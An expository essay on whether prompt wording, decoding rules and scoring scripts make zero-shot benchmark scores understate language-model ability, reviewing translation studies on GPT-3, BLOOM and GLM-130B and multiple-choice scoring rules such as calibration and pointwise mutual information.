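# Do Prompting and Decoding Choices Hide What Language Models Can Do Zero-Shot?

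## What a zero-shot score measures and where it can lose points

In a zero-shot evaluation, the evaluator gives a language model an instruction or a bare question, with no solved examples, and marks the text that comes back. A k-shot evaluation puts k solved examples before the question. Researchers often use zero-shot scores to say what a model can do before anyone has trained it for a particular task. But the same model can score very differently when the evaluator rewords the prompt, changes the rule that turns probabilities into text, or marks the output another way. Several research groups have raised scores by such changes alone and concluded that earlier tests had under-reported what the models could do. In other cases, the extra points had little to do with ability. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the score is produced.

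### From probabilities to a score

A base model, or pre-trained model, is a language model whose developers have trained it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), with no later training to follow instructions. For any stretch of text, the model computes a number zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

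T is the temperature, which the evaluator sets. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower T shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher T spreads it more evenly.

Suppose an evaluator prompts a base model with "French: Très bien. English:" and gets the (invented) probabilities below, and that no output is longer than two words.

| First token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Likeliest second token | Whole string at T = 1 |
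|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.33 | good (0.40) | 0.16 |
| All | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.31 | right (0.90) | 0.32 |
| Très | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | bien (0.95) | 0.14 |
| end of text | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.16 | none | 0.10 |

Decoding is the rule for turning such a table into text. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it writes "Very" and then "good". Beam search keeps the few most probable partial strings at each step. With a width of two, it keeps both "Very" and "All" and ends with "All right". The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and by that measure "All right" is twice as probable as "Very good", though it may not be the better translation. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a stick cut into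 unequal pieces. The dart lands on "Très" 15% of the time at T = 1 and 7% of the time at T = 0.5.

Default decoding means greedy choice or beam search on the model's unmodified probabilities. Beam search was long the standard in machine translation, but chat and creative-writing systems had largely stopped using it by 2026.

For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can skip decoding, compute the probability the model assigns to each option's text, and count the most probable option as its answer. If the model generates text instead, a script has to find the answer in that text before a metric compares it with a reference. For arithmetic or quiz questions, the metric is usually the share of correct answers.

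Translation has no single correct answer, so it needs a looser metric. BLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with a human reference translation, penalizes outputs that are too short, and gives a score from 0 to 100. An output in the wrong language scores near zero, and a good translation that words things differently from the reference scores too low. COMET is a neural network trained on human quality ratings. It takes the source sentence, the output and the reference, and predicts how a human would rate the translation. COMET penalizes paraphrase less than BLEU does, but its scores are harder to explain.

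### Four places to lose points

A capable model can lose points by continuing a question instead of answering it. A base model continues text, and a question on its own has many natural continuations, including a second question. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how current base models carry on the text when the benchmark requires an answer. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) made a related point about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Its probabilities cover all the ways in which any person might continue the prompt, so a vague prompt leaves room for many continuations that the evaluator did not want.

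Reynolds and McDonell also argued that solved examples mainly help a model locate a task it has already learned. A handful of translated sentences cannot teach a model French, so if adding them to the prompt makes the score jump, the vocabulary and grammar must already have been in the weights. I find this convincing for translation, but less so for tasks simple enough to learn from a few examples.

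A model can also lose points through output bias, a tendency to favour certain outputs whatever the question, such as common words, one answer label, or the language of the source text. Suppose a prompt's wording makes "yes" three times as probable as "no" before any question appears, and a question whose correct answer is "no" then doubles the odds of "no". The probabilities have moved in the right direction, but "yes" still leads by three to two, so the evaluator records an error. Calibration and pointwise mutual information, two corrections for multiple-choice tests, are both meant to remove the initial three-to-one bias.

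The search for an output string can also lose points, and finding a more probable string can make the score worse. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a translation network to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. They wrote an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable output. Greedy decoding scored 29.3 BLEU and beam search of width ten scored 30.3, but exact search scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was the empty string. Beam search kept a respectable score because it missed the most probable string for 57.7% of the sentences.

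The toy table shows how this can happen. Ending the text at once has a probability of 0.10, while a real translation loses probability with every further token. A two-word translation can still be more probable than an empty one, but a forty-word translation rarely is. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable output was empty for almost all sentences longer than that. When they forbade very short outputs, many of the most probable outputs were just above the new minimum length. The bias towards short outputs is therefore in the probabilities, and one could equally call it an output bias, but the search rule determines how much it affects the final text.

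Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for this. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, replied that a perfectly trained model could behave the same way. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples carry one of 10 junk outputs instead, then each good translation has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each junk output has probability ε/10. A good translation is therefore the most probable output as long as ε is below one third. A scientific abstract might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, in which case a junk output becomes the most probable once ε passes about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, even though sampling from the model at that rate would practically never produce one.

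Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and found that the most probable string was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two instruction-trained versions of the model, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. These results don't prove that junk in the training data caused LLaMA's empty strings. But the prompts that didn't produce an empty string were mostly requests for a single fact, where the probability is split among few good answers, as expected if the argument is right.

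Finally, the scoring method can reject a correct answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) scored the zero-shot outputs of 36 models on 15 tasks with both a script and a language model. The script searched for "Final answer:" and compared what followed with the reference, while the language model agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On free-form mathematics, Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points under the script, 29.0 of them because the script could not find an answer in the expected format. On questions about a given passage, Gemma-3 27B nearly always followed the format but still lost 28.7 points, since the matching rule often rejected wordy answers. All 36 models had been instruction-tuned. Base models, which lack this practice in following a format, probably fare worse.

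A smaller error in marking can lower a score just as much. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, gave current models the same 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. The marking script treated every dot as a decimal point, so it read the French "2.000", two thousand, as 2. Improving how the script read numbers raised the French score by about 10 points. Correcting mistranslated or ambiguous questions added another 8.4, but that change repaired the test rather than the marking.

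### What "can do" might mean

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a default procedure and the score the same weights get under a better one that adds no knowledge of the task. Many evaluators use "elicitation" more broadly. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes giving the model a Python interpreter or internet access, and having several copies criticise one another. This broader definition suits an institute that wants to know what a malicious user could achieve, but it is too broad for finding out what the weights alone contain.

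A score can be accurate even when there is an elicitation gap behind it. The 2.1 BLEU in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment correctly measures what their network produces under exact search. But it greatly understates how well the network can translate into German, because the same weights reach 30.3 under beam search. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the behaviour is a claim about a test configuration. The low score is still the useful one for someone who will run the model in exactly that configuration.

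Cognitive scientists have long called this the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity but stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised. Their clumsiness hides what they know about gravity. A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that the capacity was absent.

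In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) define a language model as the function from tokens to scores, and treat the prompt and decoding rule as background conditions. They think reliable success under some set of conditions is not enough to show that a model can do a task. If a model is told "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asked for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that it can add. They therefore also require the model to succeed reliably in those cases where its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. For addition, "attempt" means only that the output should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the phrasing changes.

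This account fits the idea of an elicitation gap well. On Harding and Sharadin's view, solved examples in the prompt mostly get the model to attempt the task, whereas asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it does. An output that merely continues the prompt would not be counted, because it is not an attempt. But if a model attempts the task on only a narrow range of questions, its success there is very weak evidence of its ability. Harding and Sharadin also concede that their test for attempts may not work for translation, which supplies much of the evidence on elicitation gaps, because any change to the input may be a relevant one.

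*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard for what a model can do. It counts a capability as present only if average performance over a range of prompts is well above a baseline and survives small rewordings. If a model translates well after one particular prompt but badly after all similar prompts, Harding and Sharadin could say that it can translate, but under the stricter definition it lacks the capability. I doubt that any fact settles which description is right. We can still report which prompts and rules produced the success, and how reliable it was.

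### Four checks on a higher score

When someone reports a higher score from a supposedly unchanged model, four questions help to decide whether the extra points belong to it.

1. Did the weights stay the same? Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, since tuning differs from training only in degree. They allow that very cheap fine-tuning can give indirect evidence about the original.

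2. Did the new procedure bring in outside information? Stahlberg and Byrne got exact search up to 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for beam search on the same subset of sentences, by fixing the length of each output. The length they used was that of the human reference, which no real user would have. Wang and colleagues have a second model score the base model's candidate answers, so some of the judgement comes from outside the base model.

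3. What did the researchers tune it on? If they tried fifty prompts on the test questions and reported the best, part of the gain is luck and will vanish on new questions. Decoding settings carry the same risk. Stahlberg and Byrne remark that dividing a string's score by its length, a common remedy for short outputs, often works only for one beam width unless someone retunes it.

4. Which outputs account for the gain? An average can rise because every translation got a little better, or because a tenth of them used to be empty and no longer are. The 10 points that GPT-5 gained in French came from answers that had been right all along. A multiple-choice score can also rise because a method pushes the model towards a label that happens to be correct more often in that particular test, and then the model has shown no new ability at all.

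## GPT-3 and BLOOM: zero-shot translation scored again with other prompts and rules

Some of the earliest claims of an elicitation gap come from machine translation experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3, its first successors, and BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022. Current models translate much better than any of these, but the old experiments are still useful because a prompt can only bring out knowledge of a language that the model already has.

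### GPT-3 and a prompt with two labels

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on French-to-English sentences from WMT 2014, a public set of translated news. The version with 13 billion parameters scored 22.4 BLEU zero-shot and 38.3 with 64 example translations. People commonly interpreted this as the model learning from the examples as it read them. Reynolds and McDonell thought that examples mostly show a model which of its learned tasks to perform, so they looked for a prompt that would do this without examples.

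OpenAI's zero-shot prompt was apparently a question, which Bawden and Yvon (2023) give as "what is the L2 translation of sentence", where L2 is the target language, in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*. Reynolds and McDonell replaced the question with two labels, "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" on the next line for the model to complete. They also tried a sentence saying that a masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase. They ran both prompts on Curie, a GPT-3 model in OpenAI's API that they took to be the 13B version.

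| Prompt and model | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompts, 13B, as OpenAI reported | 22.4 | 31.4 | – | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's prompts, Curie | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 | – |
| Two labels, Curie | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 | – |
| Masterful translator, Curie | 32.9 | – | – | – |

With the two labels and no examples, Curie scored 14.6 points more than with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, and 5.4 more than with ten examples in OpenAI's format. Adding ten examples to the labelled prompt raised its score by only 0.1 points.

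Reynolds and McDonell found that under OpenAI's prompt, Curie had often not attempted a translation. It had instead continued with another French sentence, or printed underscores as if for a student to fill in. The label "English:" prevents most of these failures, because very little text continues from there in French. When the prompt is only "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, the most common failure is a second French sentence. Adding a line break makes an English continuation more likely, and putting the French in quotation marks makes it more likely still, but both help less than the label.

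If these failures explain the low zero-shot score, excluding them should bring it close to the 64-shot score. Reynolds and McDonell predicted this but didn't calculate the adjusted score. They advised benchmark designers to report scores both with and without outputs that never attempt the task.

Adding one example to the labelled prompt lowered its score from 33.3 to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell found that Curie had treated the example and the test sentence as parts of one story, so some of the example's meaning appeared in the translation. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that examples teach the model to translate, since learning from an example should not make its translations worse.

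The evidence covers only one task and one translation direction, and Reynolds and McDonell didn't fully reproduce OpenAI's results. With OpenAI's prompts, Curie scored below the published figures at every number of examples that both had tried, by seven points with one example. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that the API had changed or that OpenAI had used unpublished settings. Comparing the Curie scores of 18.7 and 33.3 is therefore safer than comparing any score with OpenAI's figures. They also couldn't fit 64 examples through the API, so it is unknown whether a long list of examples would have improved on the two labels alone.

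Curie was probably not the 13B model either. EleutherAI's *gpt3 model sizes* compared the API models with OpenAI's published results on four English benchmarks, and Curie matched the 6.7B version most closely. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending, Curie scored 68.5%, the 6.7B model 67.4% and the 13B model 70.9%. OpenAI's translation scores for the 6.7B model were 15.5 zero-shot and 36.4 with 64 examples. If EleutherAI is right, the labelled prompt more than doubled the published zero-shot score and came within about three points of the 64-shot score, which is a stronger result than it seemed when Curie was taken for the 13B model.

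A separate test found a smaller gain. *Cedille* (2022), which introduced a French language model of that name, reports zero-shot scores for the GPT-3 models on the same WMT data. Its prompt differed by one word, using the labels "French phrase:" and "English phrase:". Curie scored 27.15 with greedy decoding, far above 18.7 but six points below 33.3. The labels clearly help, but the size of the gain depends on details that neither test isolates.

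*Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021) gives better evidence that examples in a prompt can improve translation without teaching the model to translate. The researchers sampled zero-shot translations from GPT-3 and put them back into its prompt as solved examples, so the examples contained only what the model could already produce, including its mistakes. French to English still rose from 25.49 to 31.75 BLEU, and English to French from 26.19 to 29.96. The gains can't have come from a human translator's knowledge of French, so the examples must have shown the model what kind of text to write.

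### Scrambled examples and Zero-Shot-Context

Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023), in *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, damaged the translation examples in the prompt one part at a time to see which parts mattered. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a later member of the GPT-3 family. They gave it up to eight examples and tested it on 100 sentences in each direction between English and German and between English and Russian. They scored the translations with COMET-QE, a relative of COMET that predicts quality from the source and the output alone. Outputs that merely copy the source score high on COMET-QE, so they replaced every output in the source language with an empty string before scoring.

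Raunak and colleagues found that jumbling the words of the source sentences in the examples had almost no effect on translation quality, but jumbling those of the target sentences greatly reduced it. When they repeated the test from English to German with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a more recent model, it scored 34.21 with intact examples, 35.20 with jumbled sources and 25.45 with jumbled targets. They concluded that the examples matter mainly as samples of the text the model should produce.

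Part of this has a simpler explanation. A model that follows its examples closely should write jumbled German after reading jumbled German, but it doesn't write the source side, so it has no chance to copy errors there. The drop may therefore show that the model imitates bad examples well, rather than that good examples work by supplying samples of German. Quality also fell when Raunak and colleagues kept every sentence intact but paired each source sentence with the translation of another one, and it fell further as they added examples. If the model needed only samples of the target language, this swap would have done no harm.

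Zhang, Haddow and Birch (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation*, got a different result with GLM-130B, a base model trained on Chinese and English. Prompts containing only target-language sentences almost always made its translations worse, and randomly paired sentences usually did the most damage. Source sentences alone did slightly less harm than target sentences alone, except when the model was translating into Chinese. The results may differ because a base model continues whatever pattern it finds, and a list of German sentences doesn't show it how to translate. A model with instruction training may be able to identify the task from the request and need only a hint about the output. Like GPT-3, GLM-130B did benefit from examples it had translated itself.

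Raunak and colleagues then tried to supply the useful part of an example without a human translator. Their method, Zero-Shot-Context, works as follows.

1. For each test sentence, the model first writes some text of its own in the target language.
2. The evaluator adds that text to the prompt as context.
3. The model translates the test sentence with the context in view.

The method needs no sentence pairs and adds no outside knowledge, so any real gain would count towards the elicitation gap. It requires running the model twice. On the full WMT 2021 test sets, Raunak and colleagues compared it with ordinary prompts and with a variant that replaced the model's own text with a random sentence from the development data.

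| Prompt | English–German COMET-QE | English–German BLEU | English–Russian COMET-QE | English–Russian BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 32.29 | 22.6 | 35.39 | 19.8 |
| Random target-language sentence | 36.10 | – | 37.86 | – |
| Zero-Shot-Context | 37.65 | 23.1 | 40.67 | 18.8 |
| Four human examples | 40.36 | 24.0 | 39.25 | 20.2 |

Zero-Shot-Context gained more than five COMET-QE points in both directions, and into Russian it scored higher than prompting with four human examples. Its BLEU score rose by half a point into German and fell by a point into Russian. Raunak and colleagues attributed this to BLEU's known weaknesses.

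For German, wrong-language outputs could explain the difference between the COMET-QE and BLEU results. Suppose an emptied output scores 130 points below a normal translation on COMET-QE (an invented figure). If the method turned four such outputs in every hundred into normal translations, COMET-QE would rise by 5.2 points, while BLEU would rise by about 4% of its value, or roughly one point. Raunak and colleagues observed that Zero-Shot-Context considerably reduced output in the wrong language, though they give no counts. A random, unrelated German sentence produced 71% of the COMET-QE gain, which also fits this explanation, because the sentence's main contribution can only have been to show the model some German.

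The same explanation fails for Russian, because fixing wrong-language outputs should have raised BLEU there too. Russian scores also got worse on ChrF, which counts character sequences shared with the reference translation, and on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. The only evidence of better Russian therefore comes from a metric that doesn't use a reference. Human ratings might have settled the matter, but Raunak and colleagues don't report any. Their conclusion that GPT-3's zero-shot translation ability "could indeed be higher than currently reported" is reasonable for German but unproven for Russian.

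The choice of text-davinci-002 may also have made the method look more effective, since a model with a lower baseline has more to gain from a reminder. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) compared three GPT models zero-shot, and text-davinci-002 was the weakest on every language pair.

### BLOOM and the text after the translation

We can account for BLOOM's scores more exactly, because its developers published the weights and Bawden and Yvon published scores from before and after they cleaned up the outputs. The model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on data in 46 languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, explain that the team wrote its test prompts before the model's release and left them untuned to show what a new user could expect. That aim was sensible, but some of the resulting scores were very low.

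Bawden and Yvon used a labelled prompt much like the one that had worked for GPT-3, "Hindi: [sentence] = English:". On Flores-101, a test set with the same sentences in 101 languages, BLOOM scored 3.4 from Hindi to English, which would normally mean it could not translate Hindi at all. But the outputs often began with a good translation. Given a French sentence about a Wi-Fi doorbell, BLOOM translated it into English, then wrote "= Spanish:" and translated it into Spanish, then continued with German and Italian until it reached the length limit. Bawden and Yvon call this over-generation. It is a natural continuation for a base model, since a text that gives one sentence in two labelled languages may well go on to a third.

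Extra text lowers BLEU because a smaller share of the output's word sequences match the reference. If an output is nine times too long and none of the extra text matches, its score falls to about a ninth. Bawden and Yvon cut each output at the first line break or at the first equals sign followed by a label and a colon, and the score rose almost ninefold, from 3.4 to 30.2.

| Test set and direction | Zero-shot, raw | Zero-shot, cut | One example, raw | One example, cut |
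|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores-101, Hindi to English | 3.4 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| Flores-101, English to Hindi | 1.3 | 7.7 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| WMT 2014, Hindi to English | 12.1 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| WMT 2014, English to Hindi | 6.8 | 12.1 | 13.6 | 15.7 |

The length limit alone had a large effect on BLOOM's raw scores. Le Scao and colleagues followed common practice for each test set, allowing 512 tokens per sentence on Flores-101 but only 64 on WMT 2014. From French to English, the raw zero-shot scores were 2.7 on Flores-101 and 15.5 on WMT. After the outputs were cut, the scores were 40.3 and 37.2, so most of the apparent difference between the two test sets came from the length limit.

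The cutting rule does not use the reference or alter the translation itself, and anyone using the model could apply it. The points it recovers should therefore count as BLOOM's own when measuring an elicitation gap. However, the rule is specific to one prompt and misses some surplus text. In one case BLOOM translated a sentence about tigers into English and then added, on the same line, several French sentences about where tigers live and how fast they run, all of which the rule leaves in place. Base models of 2026 still lose points in similar ways, when their answers are not in the form the marking script requires.

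OPT, a Meta model trained mostly on English, serves as a control. Cutting raised its French-to-English score on Flores-101 from 2.6 to 39.4, nearly as high as BLOOM's, so OPT could already translate French well. From Hindi it scored 0.1 raw, 0.2 after cutting and 0.5 with one example. Neither change made OPT able to translate Hindi, which makes it more plausible that BLOOM's score of 30.2 reflects a real ability to do so.

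A single example in the prompt also stopped most of the over-generation. From Hindi to English, one example raised BLOOM's raw score to 35.1, and cutting the output then added nothing. The test procedure explains part of this. Each example ended with a separator made of hash marks, and in the one-shot runs the evaluation program stopped BLOOM as soon as BLOOM wrote that separator. The zero-shot prompt contained no separator to imitate. The difference between BLOOM's raw zero-shot and one-shot scores therefore partly reflects whether the model had a way to signal the end of its output.

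### How much the wording of the prompt mattered

Bawden and Yvon tried seven prompts on WMT 2014. BLOOM's raw zero-shot scores ranged over 3.0–22.0 from English to French and 10.3–26.8 from French to English. With one example, the ranges narrowed to 27.8–36.4 and 33.1–36.6. The worst prompt on average was the question that Bawden and Yvon had modelled on OpenAI's. With this prompt, about half of BLOOM's zero-shot translations into French were not in French, and only 10 of its 2,507 translations into Hindi were in Hindi. This supports Reynolds and McDonell's diagnosis for a model they did not test.

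Small changes to the labels mattered too. Bawden and Yvon ran the labelled prompt with and without the name of the source language. The best zero-shot score of any BLOOM model from English to French, after cutting the output, was 32.2 when the prompt began with "English:" and 4.6 when it didn't. Without the first label, the prompt has no clear pattern of one language followed by another. With one example to supply the pattern, the scores were much closer, at 36.3 and 33.1.

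GLM-130B was just as sensitive to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried six zero-shot templates on small test sets in English, German and Chinese. A template that labelled the source sentence and then named the target language averaged 38.78 on COMET. One that gave the sentence unlabelled, followed by an instruction to translate from one named language to another, averaged −113.80. A human reader would find the instruction at least as clear, but it leaves more ways to continue the text.

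The scoring rule can change which prompt looks best. Le Scao and colleagues reported very poor results for the labelled prompt and preferred a wordier one, "if the original version says" X, "then the L2 version should say" Y. From English to French, the wordy prompt led by 22.0 to 14.9 on raw outputs, but the labelled prompt led by 32.2 to 30.3 once surplus text was cut. The labelled prompt had produced better translations but also more surplus text. However, the comparison after cutting somewhat favours the labelled prompt, since Bawden and Yvon designed the rule for the way that prompt fails.

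### Wrong language, and what one example adds

From English to Hindi, cutting helped much less. On Flores-101 it raised the score only from 1.3 to 7.7, and adding one example to the prompt then raised it to 29.5. To find out why, Bawden and Yvon ran a language identifier over the cut outputs, but they published counts only for WMT 2014. Of 2,507 zero-shot outputs, 509 were not in Hindi, and 476 of those were in English. With one example, 76 were not in Hindi. From Hindi to English, only 38 zero-shot outputs were in the wrong language. English made up 30% of BLOOM's training data, and Hindi made up 0.7%.

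These counts allow a rough estimate of what caused the gains on WMT. The English-to-Hindi score rose by 8.9 points, from 6.8 for raw zero-shot outputs to 15.7 for cut outputs with one example. Cutting alone accounts for 5.3 of these points. If wrong-language outputs score nothing and the rest are equally good with and without the example, raising the number of Hindi outputs from 1,998 to 2,431 should lift the score from 12.1 to about 14.7, a gain of 2.6. The remaining point or so might come from better translations or from errors in these assumptions.

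COMET scores show a similar pattern. With the outputs cut, adding one example to the prompt slightly lowered BLOOM's score in three of the four WMT directions that Bawden and Yvon tested, such as Hindi to English, where it fell from 0.445 to 0.386. In the fourth, English to Hindi, where BLOOM had most often used the wrong language, the score rose from 0.053 to 0.448. By this measure, the example helped mainly by getting BLOOM to write in Hindi.

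Bawden and Yvon also tested whether the example has to be in the same languages as the task. They had BLOOM translate from Bengali to English after one example, and varied the example's language pair. With a Bengali-to-English example, BLOOM scored 29.9 both before and after cutting. With a French-to-Arabic example, it scored 8.4 before cutting and 28.0 after. That example contains no Bengali or English, so it can't have taught BLOOM the vocabulary it needed. Almost all of the lost points came from text after the translation, although the lower COMET score (0.322 against 0.444) suggests that the translations were also somewhat worse. A Hindi-to-English example did slightly better than the Bengali one, with 30.5 after cutting. The experiment shows that the content of the example matters little, but it can't show how much having an example helps, because Bawden and Yvon don't give a zero-shot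 score for Bengali.

The content of an example does sometimes leak into the translation, as Reynolds and McDonell had noticed with GPT-3. In French, "glace" can mean ice cream or a mirror. Bawden and Yvon showed BLOOM a line of dialogue about a "glace" to eat, with its English translation, and then asked it to translate the next line, about a "glace" to look at oneself in. BLOOM wrote "ice-cream", but after an unrelated example it correctly wrote "mirror". The leak can also help. When the preceding line mentioned girls, BLOOM translated "they" with the feminine French pronoun, though the test sentence alone didn't indicate the gender.

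The large English-to-Hindi gap on Flores-101 remains partly unexplained. If wrong-language outputs were as common there as on WMT, fixing them would raise the score from 7.7 to only about 9.4, far short of 29.5. BLOOM may have used the wrong language much more often on Flores-101. It may also have kept writing on the same line, where the cutting rule doesn't remove the extra text and the 512-token limit allows a lot of it. In that case, much of the apparent improvement in translation would again come from stopping at the right point. Counting the wrong-language outputs on Flores-101 and measuring output lengths would distinguish these possibilities. Later researchers addressed the wrong-language problem by changing the decoding rule instead of adding an example.

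## Multiple-choice and grammar tests: reading the answer from probabilities

If an evaluator scores a multiple-choice test only by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option after the question, run-on and wrong-language outputs don't affect the score. But an option's probability also depends on how common its words are and how many tokens it has. Evaluators correct for this in different ways, and the choice of correction can change a score by almost 25 points.

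### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". The correct answer is "whirlpool bath". But a language model spreads its probability over every string it could write next, and much of it may go to "bathtub", which means nearly the same but isn't an option. That can leave "whirlpool bath" less probable than "puddle", so the evaluator records an error even though the model gave high probability to a reasonable answer.

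Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. They also describe asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the evaluator writes the first option as "U.S. of A.", it gives "Canada" the higher probability. They conclude that researchers were underestimating what models could do zero-shot.

### Four scoring rules

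In the rules below, x is the prompt and y is an option with n tokens.

1. Raw probability is P(y | x), the product of the probabilities of the option's tokens.
2. Length-normalised log-likelihood is log P(y | x) / n, the average log-probability per token. It compensates longer options for having more factors below one.
3. Contextual calibration comes from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*. The evaluator computes each option's share p of the options' total probability, then replaces the question with a content-free input such as "N/A" and computes the shares again. If an option's new share is c, its score is p / c.
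4. Domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log [P(y | x) / P(y | d)], where d is a short stub of the prompt, such as "the answer is:", without the question. It measures how much more probable the question has made the option.

Suppose a model gives "cup", "puddle" and "whirlpool bath" the invented probabilities 0.010, 0.008 and 0.0005. The answers are one, two and three tokens long. When "N/A" replaces the question, their shares are 80%, 19% and 1%. After the stub alone, their probabilities are 0.005, 0.001 and 0.00001.

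| Option | Raw probability | Average log-probability | Calibrated score | PMI ratio (before the log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.0100 | −4.61 | 0.54 / 0.80 = 0.7 | 2 |
| Puddle | 0.0080 | −2.41 | 0.43 / 0.19 = 2.3 | 8 |
| Whirlpool bath | 0.0005 | −2.53 | 0.027 / 0.010 = 2.7 | 50 |

Raw probability picks the cup, length normalisation picks the puddle, and the other two rules pick the whirlpool bath.

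Calibration and PMI are nearly the same rule, since both divide an option's probability by its probability without a real question. Converting probabilities to shares rescales all the options equally, so it doesn't change which one scores highest. The rules therefore differ only in what replaces the question. Zhao and colleagues designed calibration mainly for tests in which every question has the same labels, such as "positive" and "negative", while PMI also suits tests whose options change with each question. Researchers have also applied PMI token by token in translation.

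Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3's answers depended strongly on things other than the question. When the prompt contained one negative and one positive film review as examples, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for the review "N/A". Without any examples, it still favoured labels that were common words. On DBPedia, a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Calibration raised the zero-shot accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia, and from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News, which has four news topics.

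With Holtzman and colleagues' own prompt and raw probabilities, GPT-3 175B scored 75.4% on AG News, and PMI lowered this slightly to 74.7%. A better prompt could therefore have produced most of the 30 points that calibration gained on that test. This still supports an elicitation gap, because the model could sort the news stories either way. But calibration and better prompts recover many of the same points, so their gains can't be added together.

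The choice of content-free input also matters. In one comparison on AG News, "N/A" raised accuracy from 48.5% to 64.5%, but "abc" raised it only to 57.3%. Zhao and colleagues averaged three inputs because that worked best on AG News, then used the same three everywhere, so their AG News result has a small advantage. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case in which "N/A" adds its own bias, in tests that ask whether one text supports another. If both texts are "N/A", they match perfectly, so the model leans towards "entailment", and the correction then wrongly penalises that label.

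### The best rule changes with the test

Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on 16 sets of questions. With GPT-3 175B, PMI had the best or joint best score on ten of them, but it scored much lower than another rule on some of the others. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent. The "no question" column gives the accuracy when the evaluator removes the question and picks the option most probable after the stub.

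| Test | Chance | No question | Raw | Length-normalised | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the exceptions to how the tests were built. GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, which tend to fit the topic but read strangely, so an ending's fluency is a good clue to whether it is correct. PMI's division removes much of that clue. In ARC-Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases that are probable in any context. Length normalisation may often work because tokenizers produce tokens of roughly equal frequency. An option's length is then a crude measure of its rarity, and dividing by length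 has a similar effect to PMI.

The "no question" column suggests that part of PMI's gain on OpenBookQA comes from the test itself. Picking the most probable option without seeing the question is right only 10.6% of the time, far below chance, so the wrong options must usually be the more common phrases. Any rule that penalises common phrases will then gain points, even if the model has understood nothing. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, the correct option is more often the common one, and PMI does badly. The pattern isn't perfect, since PMI also wins on a few tests where the "no question" score is slightly above chance.

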